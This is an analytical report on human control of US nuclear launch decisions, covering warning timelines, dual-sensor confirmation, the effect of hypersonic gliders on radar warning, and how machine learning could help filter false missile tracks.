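# Human control of nuclear launch decisions when AI processes missile-warning data in hypersonic attacks

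## How does a missile warning become a launch decision?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders. It begins with an early-warning system of satellites, radars and processing centres that detect and track missile launches. Computers have helped to run these systems for decades. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American early warning is already semi-automated, with software detecting and tracking possible launches and human operators interpreting the result. Nuclear-armed states are now starting to add machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Meanwhile, hypersonic weapons, which can manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound,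 make some warning data harder to interpret in time.

How much of this work a machine could and should take over depends on the steps between the first sign of a missile and an order to fire. No state publishes that procedure in full. The United States has disclosed the most, but the public account still relies on a few released documents, briefings for Congress and the recollections of retired officials.

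### From the first infrared signal to an order

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Military leaders advise the president, but neither they nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. The rest of the system exists to inform the president and carry out the decision.

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the most detailed public timeline of what would follow the launch of Russian missiles at the United States. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who spent his later career studying nuclear command, reconstructed the timeline.

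| Step | Minutes after launch | What could shift the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the rocket plume | 1 | Little; the engines burn for 4 to 7 minutes |
| Warning teams report their confidence | 4 | How clear the data are |
| President and advisers join a call | 4–9 | Where they are, and who answers |
| Commander briefs the president on threat and options | 9–10 | How quickly the call comes together |
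| Ground radars detect the missiles | 10–15 | The launch point |
| President deliberates | 10–17 | Disputed; see below |
| President gives the order and proves identity | 17–17.5 | Equipment and composure |
| Pentagon sends the order | 18–20 | Damage to command posts or links |
| Crews check the order and send launch signals | 20–22 | Crew performance |
| Silo-based missiles leave | 22–27 | Number of missiles in the chosen plan |
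| Russian warheads begin to detonate | 27–30 | Distance; missiles fired from nearby submarines arrive much sooner |
| Submarine missiles begin to leave | 35–40 | Depth, readiness and radio contact |

The first detection is the most certain step because it depends mostly on physics. Large rocket engines give off a great deal of heat, which the satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System detect, and the satellites send the data to ground stations. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) summarises the redacted text of a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces. Newer rules may have replaced the instruction. Under it, a control station at Buckley in Colorado combines the satellite data into reports of separate events. Staff and software then have to distinguish the launch from a background that includes aurora and solar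 glare, work out whether it threatens the United States or its allies, and notify the command centres. According to the instruction, the balance between catching every launch and sending false reports can be adjusted, but no setting eliminates false reports.

Most of the missiles the satellites detect are harmless to the United States. Hayes cites six to twenty missiles on an uneventful shift at Buckley, and hundreds may fly in a day during a regional war. Teams at STRATCOM and at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, therefore make a first attack assessment, judging whether a launch is an attack and, if so, its size and targets. In Blair's account, they have about four minutes from launch to report no, medium or high confidence that it is an attack, and a medium or high rating sends the matter to the president.

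In an interview for *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, described the next step as a call that more senior people join as the evidence gets stronger. In a massive surprise attack, the duty officers would probably bring in the president at once. On this first call, the emergency conference, advisers say what they think is happening. If the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes, the Pentagon's command centre opens a separate decision conference to select and authenticate an order.

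The president can choose from a book of prepared strike plans, ask for a new plan if there is time for planners and lawyers to review it, or do nothing and wait. To give an order, the president reads out a code from a card that staff call the "biscuit". This code proves the president's identity but does not unlock any weapon. The command centre then writes the order as an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Knight-Boyle estimates that this step can take as little as a minute. Launch crews compare the message with sealed codes from their own safes. Five two-person crews watch over each squadron of 50 silo-based missiles, and only two crews need to turn their keys to launch the missiles, which cannot then be recalled.

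The Congressional Research Service reports estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to think. Blair's timeline leaves about seven, and Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives "at best 2-3 minutes". These figures are reconstructions. Knight-Boyle also gives less than ten minutes, but her estimate is not independent, because she takes the figure from the Congressional Research Service and relies on Blair for several of the earlier steps.

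The deadline itself is easier to check. If warheads start landing at minute 27 and the silo missiles need five minutes to get away, the crews must begin firing by minute 22. They need about two minutes before that, and the Pentagon needs roughly two more. This leaves the president until minute 17 or 18. A missile from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in about half the time of one from Russia, or 15 minutes. Take the same ten minutes off and the decision falls at minute five, when on Blair's schedule the warning teams have barely reported. (That last figure is arithmetic, not a published estimate, and such a missile might be aimed at Washington rather than at the silos.)

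Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) raise a serious objection to this familiar account in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress ordered and the Institute for Defense Analyses carried out for the Pentagon. They argue that leaders would go back and forth between working out what had happened and considering what to do, rather than moving straight from warning to options to launch, and that a nuclear strike would be one possible outcome, not the default. This seems right for most crises. But they accept that in a large attack on the silos the president would have only minutes, and they describe a conference system built to allow a quick decision in that case. Blair's timeline is best read as describing only that case.

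### Why two kinds of sensor?

The main technical safeguard against a false alarm is dual phenomenology, which means confirming a warning with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. The American system usually uses infrared satellites and ground radars. The satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine in the first minutes of flight, and the radars detect the missile later by bouncing radio waves off it. Sunlight that triggers a false alarm from a satellite should not produce a radar echo, so both sensors would report the same false missile only if each made an unrelated error.

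Using two streams of data protects against a bad sensor, but gives less protection against a fault further along, where the streams meet. In 1979 somebody loaded a test scenario of a Soviet attack into the American warning system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip made the system display an attack. Chambers and colleagues mention both cases and add that people correctly identified every past false warning before it reached a presidential decision on nuclear use. Human analysts and conference participants provide further checks, since they can ask whether an attack makes sense given world events.

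Sensor coverage is also incomplete. The 2011 instruction grades each type of sensor by how much of a threat area it covers, and the top grade requires only 75 percent coverage.

The larger difficulty is timing. According to Chambers and colleagues, signals of an attack on the United States must meet the two-sensor standard (dual phenomenology) before officials assess them as a viable threat. In Blair's sequence, however, the president is briefed on the threat and the options at minute nine or ten, and the radars confirm the threat between minutes ten and fifteen. Both accounts can be true if the standard applies to what the warning teams may report as confirmed but not to what the president may do. Knight-Boyle reads it that way, and writes that a president under pressure might order a launch before the ground radars had added any evidence.

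Waiting for radar confirmation reduces the time a president has to deliberate. If the radars report at minute fifteen, the late end of Blair's range, about two minutes remain before Blair's deadline, close to Lewis's figure. A president who wants both confirmation and time to deliberate may have to give up the option of firing before the warheads land.

### Launch under attack, and the case for waiting

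Launch under attack, also called launch on warning, means firing nuclear weapons after warning of an attack but before the incoming warheads land. This option matters far more for missiles in silos than for bombers, which can take off and fly elsewhere, or submarines on patrol, which are very hard to find. A missile in a silo cannot move, so if its owner believes the warning, the choice is to fire it or risk losing it.

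A state with submarines at sea can therefore wait, because it will still be able to retaliate after the worst attack its enemy can mount, and the enemy knows this. In Blair's own timeline, the American submarines begin firing at minute 35 at the earliest, after Russian warheads have started to land, so the rush in the preceding half hour is about the silo missiles. Chambers and colleagues agree that the pressure to launch quickly would be high only in a massive strike that looked likely to succeed, which they consider extremely unlikely.

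Submarines don't remove the pressure to act on warning if the attack is aimed at the people who would give them orders. A president who expects to die in ten minutes, or to lose contact with the forces, may feel that the choice is to order a launch now or never. Successors and airborne command posts exist to remove that fear, but the public record can't establish how well they would do so under attack. The pressure to act on warning should be stronger for a state with fewer hidden weapons and a more exposed leadership.

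The United States has kept the option to launch on warning for decades despite criticism from within its own government. Declassified records posted by the National Security Archive (2019) include a critique by William Odom, a White House adviser, and a directive in which Ronald Reagan set criteria for nuclear war planning, including launch on warning. Critics say that a president who acted on one of the Cold War false alarms would have started a global nuclear war. Defenders answer that the president can always wait, and that the possibility of a prompt launch discourages an enemy from attacking the silos. Chambers and colleagues agree with the defenders and recommend keeping the capability. Both sides are guessing how a frightened person would behave in those minutes, because no president has yet had to make the choice.

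### Interceptors are a different decision

The word "launch" also covers firing an interceptor, a defensive missile meant to destroy an incoming one. These launches are already commonly automated. The American Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have modes in which software selects and engages a target while an operator supervises, because a person may be too slow to approve each shot. A mistaken shot can be terrible, particularly if the target is a friendly or civilian aircraft, but it is a far smaller error than a nuclear strike on another state.

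The 2011 instruction makes a similar distinction within the warning system. For short-range missiles in a regional war, it prioritizes speed and accepts more false reports, because troops lose little by taking cover unnecessarily. Strategic warning, which could lead to nuclear use, must be unambiguous. Regional crews must normally take two separate actions to release a report, but a site commander can reduce this to one in a crisis. Both kinds of warning rely on the same infrared satellites and some of the same ground stations, so Hayes worries that an error could spread from the regional side to the strategic one. He infers this risk from the documents and does not cite a case in which it happened.

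Three terms describe a person's role in such systems. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person authorises it. An American nuclear launch works this way, since it needs a presidential order and crews to turn keys. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself unless a supervisor stops it, as a Patriot battery does in automatic mode. With a human out of the loop, the system acts with nobody in a position to approve or stop it, like a sea mine that explodes when its sensor detects a passing ship.

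These labels apply to a particular action, and the path to a nuclear order contains many. *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (Shanahan, 2026) separates nuclear command and control, the exercise of authority over the forces, from the hardware and software that make it possible. Only a few steps in Blair's table are exercises of authority. In most of the others, people and machines collect, sort or carry information. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre, thinks the most consequential risks from AI may lie in these information-handling steps, because AI could change what commanders believe long before anyone gives it power over a weapon.

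Chris McGuire, a former American official who worked on the question in the White House, draws the boundary in much the same place in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. He wants AI throughout the warning system, where he expects it to bring large benefits, but he would leave the decision to use nuclear weapons with the president. His position is coherent, though it assumes that the president's decision stays independent of the software that prepared it.

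### What is known of Russia and China

Russia appears to have less time than the United States. Theodore Postol (2022), a physicist who has long studied early warning, estimates that Russian leaders would get seven or eight minutes of radar warning of American submarine-launched missiles, a third to a quarter of what American leaders would have. Russia publishes nothing that would confirm these figures. Postol also infers from the orbits of Russia's newest satellites that it has given up on using them to watch for launches worldwide. If he is right, Russia would often have to rely on radar alone, and its leaders would have more reason to fear dying before they could respond. Russia inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to ensure retaliation even if a strike killed the country's leaders.

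China has moved towards what the Pentagon calls an early warning counterstrike. A Pentagon report of December 2025 assessed that China uses infrared satellites and large radars to detect incoming missiles, so that it could fire back before the first one detonated. China has the two kinds of sensor that dual phenomenology needs, but it is less clear whether it requires both to agree. Richter and Tom argue in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that it probably does not, because Chinese military writers stress fast reaction and show great interest in sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate. A combined estimate can hide whether the satellite and the radar would each have raised the alarm alone.

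This evidence is suggestive at most. Richter and Tom are students working from published journals, which might not mention a secret safeguard, and they say they cannot be highly confident. They also think China is unlikely to have an automated retaliation system.

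## How do hypersonic weapons change the time and evidence available?

Blair's timeline describes an attack by ballistic missiles, whose warheads coast to their targets on paths that a computer can predict soon after the engines stop. Hypersonic weapons would take about as long to arrive over intercontinental distances, but they stay low, where ground radars can't detect them until late, and they can turn on the way. A president would therefore have less evidence at most points in that timeline.

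### Three kinds of flight

Altitude and path distinguish hypersonic weapons from ballistic missiles better than speed does. The hypersonic threshold is five times the speed of sound (Mach 5), and Wright and Tracy point out in *Hypersonic Weapons* (2023) that any ballistic missile with a range of more than a few hundred kilometres flies that fast.

A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes, and then the warhead coasts through space under gravity alone. The path that needs the least energy is a high arc. A flatter path, called a depressed trajectory, is quicker but requires more speed, so the missile can carry less payload. A hypersonic glide vehicle launches on the same kind of rocket, drops back into the upper atmosphere early, levels out and glides the rest of the way. A hypersonic cruise missile also uses a rocket to accelerate, then maintains its speed with an engine that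 burns fuel in the air rushing through it.

| | Ballistic warhead | Glide vehicle | Hypersonic cruise missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 6–7 km/s after boost, at intercontinental range | About 6 km/s at the start of a long glide, then falling; Mach 5–12 for regional types | Mach 5–10, or roughly 1.5–3 km/s |
| Altitude | Up to about 1,500 km; about 300 km on a depressed trajectory | About 50 km, sinking to 25–30 km | About 30 km |
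| Path | Largely fixed when the engines stop | Can turn throughout, but loses speed and range | Can turn under power |
| Examples | Any intercontinental ballistic missile | Russia's Avangard, China's DF-17 | Russia's Tsirkon, China's Xingkong-2 |

### How far away can a radar detect them?

Most radars work along a straight line, so the curve of the Earth hides anything low and distant. Picture a line from the radar that just grazes the ground and carries on to the missile. It makes a right-angled triangle with two lines from the centre of the Earth: one to the radar, of length R, and one to the missile, of length R + h, where h is the missile's altitude. Pythagoras gives R² + d² = (R + h)², so the greatest distance at which the radar can detect the missile is

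d = √(2Rh + h²)

With an Earth radius of 6,371 km, a ground radar can see a warhead at an altitude of 1,200 km from about 4,090 km away, and a glider at 40 km from about 715 km away. At 5 km/s, the glider would reach a radar at the target about 2.4 minutes after coming into view.

These distances are maximums, and real radars may not reach them. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (Wright and Fetter, 2026) estimates a detection range of perhaps 1,000 km for a warhead orbiting at an altitude of 120 km, compared with the 1,240 km given by the formula.

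Slower weapons stay in a radar's view longer, even though they fly lower. A glider that has slowed to 3.5 km/s at an altitude of 37 km would be in view for 3.3 minutes. China's Xingkong-2 reportedly averaged about 1.7 km/s at an altitude of 30 km in a 2018 test, which would keep it in view of a radar at the target for about six minutes. Such a missile would have been launched from much closer to the target.

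A radar placed well forward of the target helps only for a while. A glider passing directly over it at an altitude of 49 km would cross its whole field of view in four or five minutes and then disappear below the horizon. The formula does not apply to over-the-horizon radars, which bend their signals around the Earth.

Infrared satellites should detect the launch of a long-range hypersonic glider as early as that of a ballistic missile, because the glider rides a rocket just as big and hot. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) assumes that a long-range missile's engines burn for three minutes, which is ample time for satellites that already detect much smaller rockets. But with a glider, defenders lose the radar confirmation that normally follows satellite detection, and the early estimate of the target that comes with it.

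### Tracy and Wright's flight times

To test whether gliders arrive sooner than ballistic warheads, Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, simulated launching one of each on the same type of rocket over a round, non-rotating Earth. Each weighed one tonne. They based the glider on the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle that flew in 2010 and 2011. Its crucial property is its lift-to-drag ratio, the amount of lift it gets for each unit of air resistance. They used a ratio of 2.6, which Acton (2015), in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons*, had estimated from test-flight data. An ordinary aircraft can reach 15 to 20.

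Because the glider has so little lift relative to its drag, it slows down throughout its glide. In the model, it begins gliding ten minutes after launch, 3,100 km from the launch site, at 6.1 km/s. A glider that starts at 6 km/s loses half its speed over the next 6,000 km. The trip from western Russia to the eastern United States takes about 25 minutes, slightly less than a ballistic missile takes on its usual high arc and slightly more than one takes on a depressed trajectory.

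Assuming equal weights favors the glider, because a modern nuclear warhead in its heat shield can weigh half a tonne or less. With that lighter load, the same rocket on a depressed trajectory would cover 8,500 km in about 21 minutes. A glider with a better lift-to-drag ratio would outperform the HTV-2, but engineers have tried to improve that ratio since the 1950s with little success. The flight-time result looks solid, and later critics of the paper did not dispute it.

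### The argument over heat

The criticism was about whether satellites could follow the glider after its rocket burned out. At these speeds, air heats the glider's skin to well over 1,000 degrees, so it glows in the infrared. Tracy and Wright calculated the brightness of this glow and concluded that the newer American satellites, the Space-Based Infrared System, could follow the glider for essentially the whole glide, and the older Defense Support Program satellites for about three quarters of its maximum range.

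Candler and Leyva (2022), in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission From a Generic Hypersonic Glide Vehicle*, simulated the airflow in detail and found that the glider would be far dimmer than Tracy and Wright had estimated. Tracy and Wright had in effect assumed that the nose was tilted up by 5.5 degrees, an angle at which the vehicle would have almost no lift and could not stay level. The correct angle was about 14 degrees, which shelters the upper surface (the side a satellite looks down on) from the oncoming air. Candler and Leyva also found that the heating formula overestimated the heating.

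| Glider at 6 km/s, in kilowatts per steradian (power sent in a given direction) | Older satellites' band | Newer satellites' band |
|---|---|---|
| Tracy and Wright's estimate | 43 | About 370 |
| Candler and Leyva's estimate | 2.95 | 22.1 |
| Faintest source the satellites could detect (estimated) | 20 | 6 |

Tracy and Wright (2023), in a response under the same title, welcomed the new data and noted that the newer satellites could still detect the glider, which had been their main point. They added that an earlier simulation of the same vehicle by Niu and colleagues had produced about 100 kilowatts per steradian in conditions where Candler and Leyva got about 18. A difference in altitude explains part of that gap, but nobody has explained the rest.

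Tracy and Wright are right that their conclusion survives, but by a much smaller margin. The glider was about sixty times brighter than the detection limit in the first version of their argument and is less than four times brighter in the second. The real limit is secret, so they use an outside estimate from a 2004 study of an imaginary sensor built with commercial technology. A fivefold error in that estimate would not change the first version's conclusion but could overturn the second's. Gliders also dim as they slow, and Tracy and Wright accept that detection becomes doubtful near Mach 5.

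### What officials would not know

The first gap in the evidence is the target. Satellites and radars can normally give a good prediction of where a ballistic warhead will land about 20 minutes before it does. For a glider, they can only predict an area, which shrinks as the glider flies because every turn uses up speed and range. In Tracy and Wright's original model, the glider became too faint for the newer satellites once it had slowed to 1.6 km/s, when it could still reach any point in an area about the size of Pennsylvania. If Candler and Leyva are right about the brightness, it would fade sooner, while it was moving faster and could reach a larger area. This matters for attack assessment because the same early track might be consistent with a strike on missile silos, the capital or an air base, and these call for very different responses.

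Officials also wouldn't know whether the weapon was nuclear, because infrared satellites and radars measure heat and motion, not what a warhead contains. The United States became interested in long-range gliders partly to avoid this confusion. Its long-range ballistic missiles carry only nuclear warheads, so firing one with a conventional warhead might look like the start of a nuclear war, and planners hoped a glider's path would look different. But the HTV-2 flew on a converted intercontinental missile. At minute four, when the warning teams have to report their confidence, the glide has not begun and the only evidence is the rocket's heat.

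American programmes have since moved to shorter-range weapons with non-nuclear warheads, which makes a mistaken intercontinental alarm less likely and a mistaken regional alarm more likely. These weapons may come from a truck, ship or aircraft close to the other side's border. Russia's Kinzhal, a ballistic missile that an aircraft releases in flight, reportedly has a range of up to 1,500 km, so the launch point is little help in working out who or what is under attack. The launch may also be one of many in a war where missiles are fired every day.

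### Two time budgets

The table below compares a ballistic missile with two gliders. The ballistic column follows Wright and Fetter, who adapt Blair's timeline. The two glider columns are inferred from the flight models and the line-of-sight formula, assuming warning teams work at the same pace in each case.

| Minutes after launch | Ballistic missile, intercontinental | Glider, western Russia to eastern US | Glider, 1,200 km |
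|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the rocket | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Warning teams report their confidence | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Glide begins | – | 10 | About 4 |
| Radar detects the weapon | 10 | About 22, from the target | About 4, from the target |
| Officials can predict the target well | 10 | After 22 | In the last minutes |
| Latest order for launch under attack | About 20 | About 15 | None possible |
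| Impact | 30 | 25 | About 8 |

The latest order falls about ten minutes before impact, as it does in Blair's timeline.

The intercontinental glider gives the president five minutes less to decide. Worse, the launch deadline now comes about seven minutes before a radar at the target could confirm the attack. Forward radars might close some of that gap if the glider passed near them.

Wright and Fetter say that under current doctrine the United States can launch its silo missiles on warning only after both satellites and radars have detected the attack. If that rule holds, a glider makes an American launch under attack less likely, because radar confirmation would come too late. That is a fairly safe way for the system to fail. The risk is that a government worried about losing its silo missiles drops the radar requirement, or that, as Knight-Boyle suggests, a president was never bound by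 it.

Wright and Fetter's timeline for a fractional orbital bombardment system is a useful check on the inferred column. Such a system puts a warhead into a low orbit and brings it down before it completes the orbit. Like a glider, it stays low and hides its target. In their timeline, radars detect it at minute 15, its target becomes clear at minute 18 and it detonates at minute 20. This cuts the time leaders have after being alerted from about twenty minutes to ten. Wright and Fetter still think the United States could respond, so an attacker couldn't count on escaping retaliation.

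They worry much more about warning times under ten minutes. An attacker would need only five warheads, or ten to allow for failures, to hit the White House, the Pentagon and the main alternative command posts and their aircraft. A glider fired from close by might create that danger, but one that takes 25 minutes to cross the Arctic doesn't.

The regional column assumes a weapon with the reported range of China's DF-17. In an online supplement to their 2023 paper, Wright and Tracy derive equations for how a glider slows. By these equations, a glider that starts gliding at 3 km/s with 600 km to go arrives in just under four minutes, at about 2.3 km/s. The boost and coast before the glide take roughly another four minutes.

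Eight minutes is too short for anything like the American procedure, but a ballistic missile would also take about eight minutes to cover the same distance. It would climb to about 300 km, so a radar at the target could detect it perhaps two minutes after launch, compared with four for a glider. Gliding therefore reduces the defender's radar warning by about two minutes here, and the rest of the time pressure comes from the short distance. New Delhi and Islamabad are less than 700 km apart, so warning times between them would be dangerously short even without hypersonic weapons.

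### New satellites in low orbit

To compensate for late radar detection, the US Space Force's Space Development Agency is building a large network of satellites about 1,000 km up to track the weapons from space. A sensor at that height receives roughly 1,300 times as much of a glider's light as one 36,000 km away, where most older infrared satellites sit. But by the same line-of-sight formula, a satellite at 1,000 km can see only about 3,700 km to its horizon, so continuous tracking takes dozens of satellites, each passing tracking of the glider to the next.

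The agency has made steady progress, but it is easy to overstate. It began launching a 28-satellite demonstration in 2023. In February 2024 the Pentagon launched the last four tracking satellites of that demonstration, along with two missile-tracking prototypes from the Missile Defense Agency (Albon, *Pentagon launches six satellites to boost missile tracking capability*, 2024). The first operational group, Tranche 1, will have 126 satellites for moving data and 28 for tracking missiles. According to Executive Gov's *SDA Launches Fourth Tranche 1 Plane With Northrop Satellites*, the fourth of ten launches, in October 2026, brought the number in orbit to 84, and the network should start to provide military services in 2027. That launch and the previous one each carried 21 data satellites (Smith, *SDA's Third Tranche 1 Launch Puts 21 More Data Transport Satellites*, 2026). Four launches of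 21 make 84, so probably none of the 28 tracking satellites had been launched yet.

A second group will add 54 tracking satellites, some with sensors precise enough to guide interceptors. By January 2026, Sierra Space had finished the bare structures of nine of them (Oxford, 2026, *Sierra Space finishes first plane of SDA missile tracking satellite structures*).

Wright and Tracy doubt that such networks are worth the money for missile defence. They argue that ground and ship radars can already detect a regional glider in time to fire at it, and that the defender needs a better interceptor instead. Their point is fair for defence but doesn't carry over to nuclear warning, where officials want to know much earlier what is coming and where it is going, which a continuous track could show.

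The new satellites could not replace the radar. They are infrared sensors, like the old ones, so agreement between old and new satellites is weaker evidence than agreement between infrared and radar (dual phenomenology). Viewing from several angles would expose some errors, such as a glint of sunlight that only one satellite can see, but it would help less with a fault in the software that joins the brief detections into a track.

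### How much of this is new?

Senior American officers have described hypersonic weapons as transformative. In 2019 the head of STRATCOM told the Senate that a ballistic missile takes roughly 30 minutes to reach the United States and that a hypersonic weapon could take half as long or less, depending on its design and launch point. *Hypersonic Aircraft* argues more broadly that leaders who can no longer rely on warning, or on their forces surviving, feel pressed to use those forces before they lose them.

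Tracy and Wright reply that the general compared a hypersonic weapon fired from nearby with a ballistic missile fired from Russia. A ballistic missile fired from a nearby submarine would arrive just as quickly, and submarines have carried such missiles for decades. Tracy and Wright attribute the exaggeration to the Pentagon's interest in funding for new weapons and satellites. They may well be right, but that motive is much harder to demonstrate than a flight time.

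The sceptics therefore have the better argument on speed, but their case is weaker on evidence. A ballistic warhead on a depressed trajectory still rises to about 300 km, where a radar can detect it from nearly 2,000 km away, and it can't change where it will land until the very end of its flight. A glider stays out of the radar's view for longer and can change its landing point earlier in its flight.

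There is a precedent for weapons that avoid radar and shorten warning time. In 1968 the Soviet Union declared operational a fractional orbital weapon designed to approach from the south, behind the American radars, and to give about three minutes' warning once it began its descent. The United States built a large south-facing radar in Florida, which began work in 1969 and still operates, and did not need to hand any decision to a machine.

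The United States could accept that answer, and it also has satellites that detect the launch. A state that depends on its radars is in a worse position. If Postol is right that Russia has given up watching for launches worldwide from space, Russian leaders might have no warning of a low-flying weapon fired from outside their satellite coverage until it crossed a radar's horizon, two to six minutes before impact.

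## What can machine learning add to missile warning?

An infrared satellite records the brightness of many small patches of the Earth. Software then works out which patches contain a missile, how it is moving, what it is and where it might land. Conventional programs already do most of this using physics and hand-written rules. Machine learning can probably improve several of the steps, especially telling real tracks from false ones. But the public evidence is thin. It consists of one Space Force test, some contractors' claims and a lot of academic work on simulated missiles.

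### From a hot spot to a track

Conventional software estimates how bright each patch should be, subtracts that from what the sensor recorded and reports a detection if the remainder exceeds a threshold. A low threshold catches fainter targets but lets in more noise. Engineers commonly choose a tolerable rate of false detections and then catch as many real targets as that rate allows, which statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson criterion.

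*A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) applies this rule to an imaginary sensor 36,000 km up, with a tolerated false-alarm probability of one in a million. If the noise follows a bell curve, the threshold is about 4.75 times the typical noise. The plume of an intercontinental missile is 780,000 times as strong as the noise, so the sensor can't miss it. The body of an SR-71, a very fast American spy plane, gives a signal 7.8 times the noise, and the sensor would detect it 99.89 percent of the time. A civilian jet's signal is a tenth as strong as the SR-71's and would almost never cross the threshold. The method also applies to real satellites, but these figures don't, because the imaginary sensor could detect a source about a hundred times fainter than the limit Tracy and Wright used for the real ones.

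If software runs a detection test with a one-in-a-million false alarm rate on every pixel of a million-pixel image, it will produce about one false detection per image. A neural network could help by learning what sunlit cloud or aurora looks like at a particular place and season. With a better estimate of the background, the software can use a lower detection threshold without producing more false detections.

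Linking detections across successive images removes most of those caused by random noise. The software predicts where a moving object should appear in the next image and accepts a new detection only if it falls inside a small region around that point, called a gate. If the gate covers 100 of the million pixels, random noise would put a detection in it about once in 10,000 images, and three times in a row about once in a trillion attempts.

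The false tracks that survive this step therefore probably come mostly from real things that last for a while and seem to move, such as sunlight reflecting off clouds. Machine learning may help identify these because, unlike random noise, they have patterns that a model can learn.

### Following a missile that turns

To place the gate, the software needs an estimate of the object's motion. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which predicts the object's next position from its current motion, compares the prediction with the new measurement and settles on a point between the two:

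new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction (the square of its typical error) and R is the variance of the measurement. If the prediction is typically off by 1 km and the measurement by 3 km, K is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, so the filter moves a tenth of the way towards the measurement. This works very well for a ballistic warhead, because gravity makes the prediction reliable.

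A glider can turn, which makes the prediction wrong in a way the filter does not allow for. A glider that accelerates sideways at one g (the acceleration of a falling object) is 4.4 km from its original straight path after 30 seconds and nearly 18 km from it after a minute. A filter with K at 0.1 treats most of the growing gap as measurement error, so its track lags behind the missile. Eventually the detections may fall outside the gate, and the software then drops the track or starts a second one for the same missile. Engineers can prevent this by adding uncertainty to every prediction, but the track then jumps about when the missile is flying straight.

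Engineers were working on this problem long before hypersonic gliders. *A Survey of Manoeuvring Target Tracking Methods* (2015) covers filters that adjust their uncertainty as they run, and the interacting multiple model method, which runs several filters side by side. One filter might assume straight flight and another a left turn. After each measurement, the software gives more weight to the filters that predicted it well. In a simplified case with two filters, suppose straight flight starts with 90 percent of the weight and a turn with 10 percent. If each measurement is five times as likely under a turn as under straight flight, the turn has 36 percent of the weight after one measurement and 74 percent after two.

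This method's weakness is that somebody has to list the manoeuvres and tune each filter. The survey also cites a comparison in which a more cautious design, the H-infinity filter, did no better than a well-tuned Kalman filter but suffered less from bad tuning. Nobody can be sure how to tune a filter well for a foreign weapon that has flown a handful of times.

A learned model could pick up manoeuvre patterns from thousands of example flights. Researchers have tried several kinds of neural network on the problem, and some combine a network with a conventional filter. *Reinforcement Learning for Target Jerk Estimation in Interceptor Homing Phase* (2026) uses trial-and-error learning to estimate a target's jerk, the rate at which its acceleration changes. That work covers the last phase of an interceptor's flight, when the target is close, whereas early warning has to work from much farther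 away.

Some of this research is much weaker than its abstracts suggest. Baradaran (2025), in *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures*, trained a combination of three kinds of neural network to predict a hypersonic missile's next position and reported high accuracy, with an average error of 1.83 percent. The missile was simulated, starting at 5.1 km/s and an altitude of 80 km, with its position given every tenth of a second for five minutes. The typical error was 3,330, presumably in metres, but the missile moves only about 510 m in a tenth of a second. If the error refers to the next position, as the method implies, a program that assumed the missile did not move would have been more accurate. The published equations also do not let the missile turn left or right, so the test left out the manoeuvres that make gliders hard to track.

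Learned trackers could still work. A military laboratory with real test-flight data might have a far better one than any published, and it would have good reason to keep it secret. The public case for using them on gliders still rests mostly on a reasonable expectation that they will work.

### The false-track project

The evidence is better for the simpler task of deciding whether a finished track is a missile. Conventional software uses rules and templates, for instance checking whether an object brightens and accelerates like a known type of rocket. In 2022, the US Space Force held an internal ideas contest, won by a proposal to train software on tracks that operators had already dealt with. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) gives the fullest public account of the proposal.

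According to Sodders, Space Force staff track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The new software uses dozens of features of each track, including motion, speed and altitude, to classify it in real time as real or false. A proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks showed that the software could cut false tracks by 80 percent without discarding a single real event. The strength of that last result depends on how many of the tracks were real, which the Space Force has not published. The study probably predates 2023, because Kane gave the same figures when announcing the software's $3 million prize in *Three innovative ideas win fast-track funding in SSC’s inaugural Fight Tonight Competition*. The prize went towards a total budget of $5.4 million.

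The table shows the effect an 80 percent cut would have if operational results matched the study. The 6,500 and 1,200 are published figures, and the rest are calculated.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Potential events a month | 6,500 | About 1,300 |
| False events for each real one | 1,200 | 240 |
| Average time between potential events | 6.6 minutes | 33 minutes |

The filter would be a large improvement for the people on shift, who would have about half an hour for each event instead of under seven minutes. It would do much less to make any single alarm believable, since 240 of every 241 remaining candidates would still be false. People or other software would still have to check those candidates.

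The published counts are also hard to reconcile. If 1,200 of every 1,201 candidates are false, 6,500 candidates a month include only five or six real events. Yet Hayes reports six to twenty missiles on a quiet shift at Buckley, or at least 180 a month even with one shift a day. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives an older official count of more than 300 missile events and 10,000 "events of interest" in a typical year, or roughly 30 events of interest for each missile event. Perhaps the Space Force counts its 1,200 false alarms at an earlier stage of processing, before other software removes most of them. The 80 percent cut could still be right, but the figure of 240 depends on the 1,200 being accurate.

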